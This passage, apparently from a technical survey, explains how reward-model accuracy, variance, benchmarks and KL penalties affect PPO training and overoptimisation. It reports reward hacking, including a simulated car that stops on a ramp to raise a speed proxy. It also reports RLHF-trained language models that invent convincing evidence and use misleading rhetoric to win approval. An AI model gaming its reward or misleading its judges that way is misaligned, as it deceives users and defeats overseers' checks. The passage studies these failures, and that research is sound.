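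The result depends heavily on $D$. The delivery robot's faulty reward model correctly ranks giving way above passing slowly, but wrongly ranks squeezing past above both. Its accuracy is 92 per cent on pairs sampled from the robot's initial behaviour, where squeezing past is rare, but 33 per cent if the three possible pairs of actions count equally.

### Accurate rewards that barely differ

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Both reward models below rank the robot's three actions perfectly.

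| Action | Probability | Score, model A | Score, model B | Advantage, model A | Advantage, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give way | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.42 | +0.288 | +0.008 |
| Pass slowly | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.312 | −0.012 |
| Squeeze past | 0.02 | −2.0 | 0.38 | −2.712 | −0.032 |

In the simple softmax policy described earlier, the logit for giving way at first rises about 34 times as fast under model A as under model B.

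Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this effect using *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

The variance of the scores is half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled answers. For the robot, it is 0.23 under model A and 0.0001 under model B.

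Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the time the expected true reward takes to rise by any fixed amount. The bound is proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Model B's variance is about 2,000 times smaller than model A's, so its bound is about 13 times longer. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and so are the higher derivatives that could make it grow quickly, so the policy takes a long time to leave a nearly flat part of the objective.

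Two further theorems apply to policies that store a separate logit for every answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and a very inaccurate one that makes it fast. With a thousand possible answers, the inaccurate one may rank as few as 0.2 per cent of pairs correctly. Training is still fast because this model scores one good answer far above the rest, whose order hardly matters. This doesn't imply that accurate reward models usually make training slow. Razin and colleagues show that at almost every level of accuracy, some reward models make training fast and others make it slow.

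The other theorem is that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose a reward model scores giving way at 0.42, passing slowly at 0.40 and squeezing past at −2. For a reckless robot that squeezes past in a fifth of encounters, the reward variance is about 0.93, and training quickly makes it squeeze past less often. For a careful robot that never squeezes past, the variance is about 0.0001, and the robot learns almost nothing about when to pass slowly and when to give way.

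### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a strong public reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own answers and some between answers in a public dataset. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six and the true reward, with scores rescaled to a common range.

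| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned only from the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.40 with accuracy, averaged over both kinds of answer. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain than either did alone, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the squeezed one was designed to have high accuracy and low variance, so the negative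 correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward could work better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell. Reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

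A reward model with high variance also needs to be accurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much as that score.

These experiments used RLOO, with some checks using GRPO. They support the theory for policy gradients in general but don't measure how much PPO's critic or its usual normalisation would change the result.

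### What normalising advantages can fix

Normalising the advantages in each batch changes model B's to +0.79, −1.09 and −2.97, which are large enough to learn from. If the scores contained no noise, normalisation would remove most of model B's disadvantage.

But normalisation enlarges noise along with real differences. If irrelevant details, such as the lighting in a clip, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both models' scores, real differences between actions account for 99 per cent of the variance in model A's scores but only 4 per cent in model B's. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change the overall pattern. They suggest sampling more answers per prompt or training reward models to leave wider gaps between good and bad answers.

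Dividing a whole batch by one number also leaves differences between prompts in place. If half the robot's encounters get scores like model A's and half get scores like model B's, the advantage of giving way is still 34 times larger in the first half. If a reward model gave good and bad responses nearly the same score only on dangerous requests, the policy would learn little about those requests, even if the spread of scores across the whole batch looked normal.

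Normalising rewards can't correct a wrong ranking. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 public reward models and normalised the rewards in every batch. For one of the language models, the change in true reward still ranged from a gain of 0.46 to a loss of 1.95.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used those runs to test a measure that excuses some ranking mistakes. An answer that scores below the policy's average generally doesn't gain probability, so *harm-aware accuracy* counts a pair as correct whenever

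$$r(y^-) < \max\{\,r(y^+),\ \bar V\,\}$$

where $y^+$ is the better answer, $y^-$ is the worse one and $\bar V$ is the average score of ten answers sampled from the policy. Suppose a reward model scores giving way at 0.8, squeezing past at 0.6 and passing slowly at 0.5. The last two are in the wrong order, but the robot's average is 0.68, so the measure forgives the mistake. It would not forgive a score of 1.5 for squeezing past.

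The table compares this measure with plain accuracy. The rank correlations, derived from the published results, show how well each measure predicted the gain in true reward. The shortfall is the share of the largest available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

| Policy | Correlation, plain | Correlation, harm-aware | Shortfall, plain | Shortfall, harm-aware |
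|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.11 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helped with the two Llama models. It made almost no difference for Qwen, where almost every mistake still counted, and it led to a worse choice of reward model for OLMo. Many of the reward models produced similar gains, so some of the ranking depends on small differences.

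A developer could not have predicted the most worrying failure from either ranking accuracy or harm-aware accuracy. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly and was the best of the 13 for OLMo. But training with it made the smaller Llama model so much worse that a GPT judge preferred the trained version's answers to the original's less than 1 per cent of the time. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that Llama model was 85 per cent, about the same as that of several reward models that worked well.

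Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by how probable its answers are under the starting policy, since errors on improbable answers have little effect at first. The weighting didn't consistently improve the predictions, and it could be dangerous in a safety test. Weighting the robot's three pairs by the probabilities of their actions raises the faulty reward model's accuracy from 33 to 92 per cent, even though PPO can later make squeezing past common.

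Robust evaluation of reward models remains an open problem. Rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward, and test sets often miss relevant prompts and answers. In one study, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results of training much less well than accuracy on the prompts used for training.

### How well benchmarks predict PPO results

In most of RewardBench 2, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The benchmark's six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with performance on other tasks in two ways. One used *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, without any training. Across 113 reward models,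 benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results.

They also ran PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy scored 54.1 on average over nine tasks.

| Group of reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
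| Different starting model or different training prompts | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models but was almost no help in choosing among the nine good ones. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

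The reward model and the policy may not always need to come from the same family. In experiments by Shang and colleagues, most reward models from other families improved the policy, although those experiments measured a different outcome and used a different algorithm. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, which could hide problems that some reward models cause later in training.

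Later work also finds that static tests miss differences that appear in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly under best-of-N, but two led to rapid reward hacking under PPO. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, have a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks.

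The best choice of reward model can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a specially trained reward model that reasons before judging with its off-the-shelf version. The policy that learned from the specially trained version peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the off-the-shelf version was rated 542.

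If a reward model writes out its reasons, checking them may help. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies. A score that also included a check of the reasons had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 across three benchmarks. The comparison included the paper's own reward models, so it needs repeating on models from other groups.

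A reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how well a policy trained on it will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the true reward for the others. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Testing more answers per prompt improved the predictions, even with the same annotation budget. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a correlation of 0.77 between its benchmark and later performance, and suggested that a reward model's lower-bound performance may be more predictive than its average.

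### Testing for safety

The overall RewardBench 2 score can hide a serious weakness because it weights its six parts equally. A fall from 90 to 60 per cent on safety would lower it by only 5 points. The nine good reward models in the PPO experiment differed by much more than that, almost 19 points, and still produced equally good policies.

A safety test needs enough rare, severe cases, with their results reported separately. To be 95 per cent confident that a reward model gets fewer than one in a hundred severe cases wrong, a tester needs about 300 such cases without an error. Someone will have to write or stage most of them. The test should also record how far each wrong score is above the policy's average score, because PPO uses that gap as the advantage when it reinforces a response.

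The test cases should include behaviour that the policy may reach later. By round 18 of the earlier example, the robot squeezes past in 53 per cent of encounters. On pairs sampled from the robot's behaviour in that round, the same faulty reward model has an accuracy of 17 per cent instead of 92. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) showed, in a small simulation with a known true reward, that a reward model that was accurate for the initial policy quickly became less accurate as the policy changed, and that the true reward rose and then fell.

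One practical test is a short trial run of PPO, after which people judge the answers that the reward model scored highest. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that PPO results were easier to predict from pairs that compared a top-ranked answer with a mid-ranked one, which also suggests that testing should focus on high-scoring answers. A trial covers only the behaviour that appeared in that run, so a different random seed or a longer run could still expose new errors.

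A safety test should report missed harms and false alarms separately. For a language model, a missed harm is a dangerous request for which the reward model scores a harmful answer above a refusal. A false alarm is a harmless request for which it scores a refusal above a good answer. Both definitions compare answers to the same prompt because a learned reward has no fixed zero point.

Suppose a test has 900 harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones. Two reward models each make 50 mistakes, the first only on dangerous requests and the second only on harmless ones. Both are 95 per cent accurate, but the first treats half of the dangerous requests as harmless, while the second treats about 6 per cent of the harmless requests as dangerous. PPO could train a policy to help with dangerous requests if it used the first model, or to refuse ordinary questions if it used the second.

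RewardBench 2 gives a single accuracy figure for its 450 safety prompts, and the leading reward models score between 88 and 97 per cent. Malik and colleagues describe each item as having one answer that doesn't comply with the request and three that do. If the non-compliant answer is always the correct one, a reward model that always preferred the refusal would get a perfect score, and the test could not detect false alarms.

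## How far PPO can optimise an imperfect reward model before results worsen

No test finds every error in a reward model, so developers also need to know how long PPO can train on one before the true reward starts to fall. Measuring this with human judges is expensive because they would have to rate many answers from every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second, larger reward model instead of human judges.

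### A reward model in place of the human judges

The large reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. In each run, PPO then trained a language model on the scores of one of these smaller models. The large model also scored the policy's answers during training, but PPO never used those scores.

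The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Best-of-N sampling produced the same pattern. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, but among 100 it scored a description of a tornado full of sharp debris highest. The small model's score for the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the large model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

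### The overoptimisation curve

For PPO, a simple formula fitted the true reward well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})}$$

Here $R(d)$ is the gain in true reward over the base policy, and the logarithm is natural. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its training data. Overoptimisation starts sooner when $b$ is larger.

The peak is where the slope is zero:

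$$R'(d) = a - b - b\log d = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

At that point $\log d^* = a/b - 1$, so the peak height is $d^*(a - a + b) = b\,d^*$. The gain returns to zero when $\log d = a/b$, or $d = e\,d^*$. Since the KL divergence is the square of $d$, the policy is back at its starting level when the divergence is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak.

The table uses the made-up values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$.

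| KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

Writing $d$ as a multiple $x$ of $d^*$ turns the formula into $b\,d^*\,x(1-\log x)$, so every curve of this family has the same shape. A policy at half the best divergence gets 95 per cent of the largest possible gain, and one at twice the best divergence gets 92 per cent. A developer therefore doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. But because the curve is so flat near its peak, noisy measurements of true reward will show the decline only some time after it has begun.

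The formula fails when $d$ is near zero because its slope grows without limit as $d$ shrinks, which would make the first tiny change to the policy implausibly valuable. Gao and colleagues tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which gives a finite slope at the start, but that version predicted later training substantially worse.

For best-of-N sampling, the formula $R(d) = d(a - b\,d)$ fitted better. It was chosen using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed up to $N = 60{,}000$. The PPO formula was tested less strictly. Its constants were fitted to the early part of each curve and used to extrapolate, but the formula itself was chosen after the data had been seen.

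Later work supports the rise and fall in true reward more clearly than it supports the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied three methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or PPO. It used GPT-4's judgements of summaries as the true reward. The PPO formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well. Under the quadratic, true reward would return to its starting level at 4 times the peak's divergence instead of 7.4 times, so the 7.4 figure is only a rough guide.

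### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points higher is then one point better on average, so the average true reward keeps rising with the score.

Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mostly because the policy moves away from the behaviour the reward model learned from, as in the robot examples. They link this effect to $b$ and the effect of noise to $a$.

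### What shifts the peak

With the training data held constant, larger reward models gave higher peaks. The same value of $a$ worked for reward models of all sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased. Small changes in $b$ shift the peak a lot. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from a divergence of 7.4 to about 20.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely lowered the loss. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a cross-entropy loss of 0.686 (guessing gives 0.693) and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to get past the threshold, though Gao and colleagues mention that some of their other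 internal results contradict this.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and true reward was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Results from only two sizes are weak evidence about much larger policies. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that are.

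The formula also predicts the result of training in several rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, $k$ rounds covering a total distance $d$ gain $b\,d\log k$ more than a single round covering the same distance. Running every round to its peak would give $k$ times the peak gain of one round. The gain can't keep growing indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. They did not test the prediction.

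### PPO compared with best-of-N sampling

PPO moves much further from the base policy than best-of-N sampling does for the same gain. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is only 5.9 nats when choosing from 1,000 answers. Under PPO without a KL penalty, each update starts from the result of the last one, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

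The two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. PPO at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward to achieve the same true reward, but its true reward eventually peaks higher. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large or needlessly small for the other. Divergence also doesn't measure harm by itself, because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward, and a small, targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour.

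### The KL penalty acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without penalising divergence from the base policy. When they added penalties of different strengths, policies at the same divergence had the same true reward, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping training early.

This fits the earlier calculation for the delivery robot, in which the penalty changed where training ended up. A penalty can keep the policy from going past the peak, but in these experiments it didn't raise the peak. It did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and true reward. A developer still needs some measurement of the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, just as they would to choose a stopping point.

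The result may not hold for other settings, because Gao and colleagues mostly used PPO's defaults and report some evidence that the finding on the penalty is particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also couldn't explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update, which indirectly slows the drift from the base policy, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

*ODIN* (2024), a study of reward models that favour long answers, found a similar trade-off in PPO training. A stronger penalty stopped answers from growing too long, but it also kept the policy close to its starting point and lowered its win score against other answers. The penalty made little difference when training also capped the rewards.

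Whether a penalty on divergence from the base policy can work depends partly on how extreme the reward model's errors get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish *light-tailed* errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from *heavy-tailed* ones, whose probability falls more slowly. Suppose the base policy gives an answer scoring above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand adds at least about 1 to the average score, at a divergence of only 0.006. Raising the probability of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million gives the same gain at a divergence of about 0.00001. If the base policy's probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the probability of a score above 1,000 to one in a thousand would require a divergence of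 about 1.

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore get an enormous proxy reward while staying almost identical to the base policy and being no more useful. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimisation does make the policy more useful when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, it can rise without limit as the penalty weakens. The true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, most likely because the errors weren't independent of it. For example, errors that favour length grow as answers get longer.

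Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. An automated search for high-scoring texts found only very improbable ones. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would create a divergence of 13.35 but raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring for the two reward models, though light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed and do not prove it.

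Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. They say the penalty slows training and may not improve results, but warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or a language-model judge. They propose a different regulariser.

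### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how $a$ and $b$ depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes a theory of how the data and the permitted divergence together limit the gain.

Their model treats training as choosing from a list of possible answers. Each answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The data consist of $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing their rewards. The policy can diverge by at most $K$ from a base policy that ignores rewards. Its gain in true reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

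$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit that $K$ sets on $\Delta$ follows from a standard inequality, $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every $t > 0$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A divergence of $K$ is roughly enough to pick the best of $e^K$ answers, and the best of $N$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average, which is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ when $N = e^K$.

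The data limit the policy for a similar reason. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can't do better on average than picking the best of the relevant ones.

The maximum gain therefore grows slowly with more data. With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and no limit from $K$, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.90, and a million allow 4.45. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$, so doubling the data raises the recommended divergence by only about 0.7. They also prove that, with suitable comparisons and a suitable proxy, the gain can grow at this slow rate, up to a constant factor, even when the labels are noisy.

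A test of the theory used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The outcome measured for each proxy was the highest true reward that best-of-$N$ sampling reached, with $N$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for $M$.

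These results strongly support slow growth, but not $\sqrt{\log M}$ in particular. $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. With clean labels, however, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better for the two larger proxies, by a statistically significant margin.

In the theory, as in Gao and colleagues' results, true reward at first grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. The theory's upper limit on true reward then levels off, whereas their curves fall. The proxy in the proof scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data, so an answer that appears in no comparison gets an average score. Optimising such a proxy can't make the policy worse on average. Real reward models sometimes give unfamiliar answers very high scores, and the theory doesn't predict how much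 harm that does.

The two studies also disagree about small datasets. Gao and colleagues found a threshold near 2,000 comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues' fits show none. However, Aouad and colleagues' smallest proxy was 50 times larger than the reward model Gao and colleagues used when they varied the amount of data for PPO. The theory has no term for reward model size, which mattered a great deal in the earlier experiments.

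Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and an idealised version of training with a KL penalty, which reweights a fixed set of sampled answers, but they did not train any policies with PPO. Their advice on $K$ may therefore not carry over to PPO, which needs much more KL divergence for the same gain. For 90,000 comparisons, $\log(pM)$ is at most about 11, even if every answer is relevant to every prompt. In the summarisation experiments of Huang and colleagues, PPO reached a KL divergence several times larger than that.

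### When the people giving the labels are wrong

Both studies take the large reward model's scores as correct, so neither can measure the effect of errors in human labels. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Overoptimisation can also come from a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, which their experiments leave out. The large model's scores can also be wrong. In the riddle example, choosing from 30,000 answers led to one about potholes, which the large model scored at 0.55, higher than "A sponge" at 0.48.

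With human labels, the policy might learn to produce answers that only look right. Wen and colleagues claimed in 2024 that this happens in ordinary training. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on questions about long stories and another on programming problems, and their judges accepted more wrong answers after PPO training. The last two columns of the table cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

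| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before PPO | Wrong answers accepted after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgements on similar questions | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training barely changed the share of correct answers. The judges spent at least as long on answers written after training as on those written before, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

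Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argue that faults in the set-up explain much of this. In the question task, the reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward answers only for plausible-sounding arguments, not for being correct. The policy received only the beginning of each story, and GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of these shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

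They then repeated the training with the general chat reward, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it write its argument before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it fell from about 52 to 50 per cent. With the full story available, giving correct answers was apparently a good way to earn reward.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original fall in accuracy entirely to the missing text, but their check doesn't fully support this. When they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall. The change of model or prompt must therefore have mattered too. Flat accuracy is also compatible with Wen and colleagues' claim that approval rises without correctness. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judgements, so nobody knows whether people would have found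 the new models' wrong answers more convincing.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real judges often can't check a long text either. But their paper didn't mention the missing text and presented the training as standard practice. The question-answering results are good evidence that PPO can teach a model to persuade when neither the model nor the reward model has the facts, but poor evidence about training in which both have them.

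The programming result is less affected because its reward came from running tests. But the experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it.

They don't dispute the general risk, and say that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related experiment in which, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements.

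## Wrong rewards in traffic, epidemic and insulin control

In a simulator, researchers can write the true reward as a formula, so they can measure the damage from a wrong reward without human judges or a second reward model. Pan and colleagues did this for nine faulty rewards in four simulators, and later researchers have reused three of those simulators with PPO.

### The simulators and their algorithms

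The traffic simulator, Flow, mixes automated cars with simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. In one road layout, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. In the other, one to four automated cars drive among 10 to 20 human drivers on a highway that narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

The epidemic simulator models an infection spreading between individuals in a population based on Austin, Texas. Stricter rules change how people behave, which changes how the infection spreads. The insulin simulator extends an FDA-approved model of type 1 diabetes. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a glucose monitor with noisy readings.

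The fourth simulator is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river and earns points by destroying enemies. The policy takes only the screen pixels as input and selects one of 18 actions.

Pan and colleagues used PPO for the traffic and epidemic tasks. For insulin they used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which rewards the policy for staying partly random as well as for scoring well. For Riverraid they used IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. The insulin and Riverraid results are therefore not direct evidence about PPO.

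### Nine faulty rewards

| Task and algorithm | Error in the proxy | Type of error | Did true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, PPO | Charges too little for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic, PPO | Charges too little for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic, PPO | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic, PPO | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
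| Epidemic, PPO | Charges too little for harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic, PPO | Leaves out political cost | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, IMPALA | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid, IMPALA | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontology | No | No |
| Insulin, SAC | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontology | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly. PPO trained the policies for six of the nine, including those four.

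In the table, misweighting means the proxy reward uses the right quantities with the wrong weights, ontology means it uses the wrong quantity, and scope means it covers too small an area. Acceleration in the traffic task stands for carbon emissions, so a proxy that penalizes it too little allows more pollution than the designer wanted.

Misweighting lowered the true reward in one of four cases, and wrong ontology lowered it in three of four. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish rates, but the difference is plausible because a misweighted proxy still gives some reward for every goal, whereas a policy can sacrifice a goal that the proxy omits without losing any proxy reward.

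A wrong reward can also be harmless. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose.

### The car that stops on the ramp

In the merging task, the true reward favours short commutes and the proxy favours a high average speed. Policies with small networks let the automated car join the highway, which slows the other cars slightly. Policies with larger networks stop the car on the ramp so that it never merges. This raises the average speed, because highway traffic no longer has to make room, but it also raises the average commute time, because the people in the stopped car never arrive.

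A made-up example shows how both averages can rise. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one automated car is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go.

| | The car merges | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the highway cars | 25 m/s | 27 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 24.8 m/s | 25.7 m/s |
| Average journey time, counting ten minutes for the stopped car | 40.5 s | 63.8 s |

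Speed can't fall below zero, so stopping one car lowers the total speed in the proxy reward by at most 20 metres per second. The 20 highway cars make up for that if each gains more than 1 metre per second. Journey time has no upper limit, so the true reward keeps falling for as long as the car is stopped. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same behaviour in their experiments, where the stopped car also blocks the cars behind it.

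The error in the formula is small. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the terms for a version of this task. The proxy and true rewards both count acceleration with a weight of 1 and the distance between cars with a weight of 0.1. The only other term, also weighted 1, is speed in the proxy and commute time in the true reward.

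### Early restrictions and their political cost

In the epidemic task, the proxy reward includes public health and the economy but leaves out politics. The policy with the larger network tightens restrictions earlier than the one with the smaller network. Early action keeps infections down, so the larger policy does well on both proxy goals, with low intensive care use and a low average level of restrictions.

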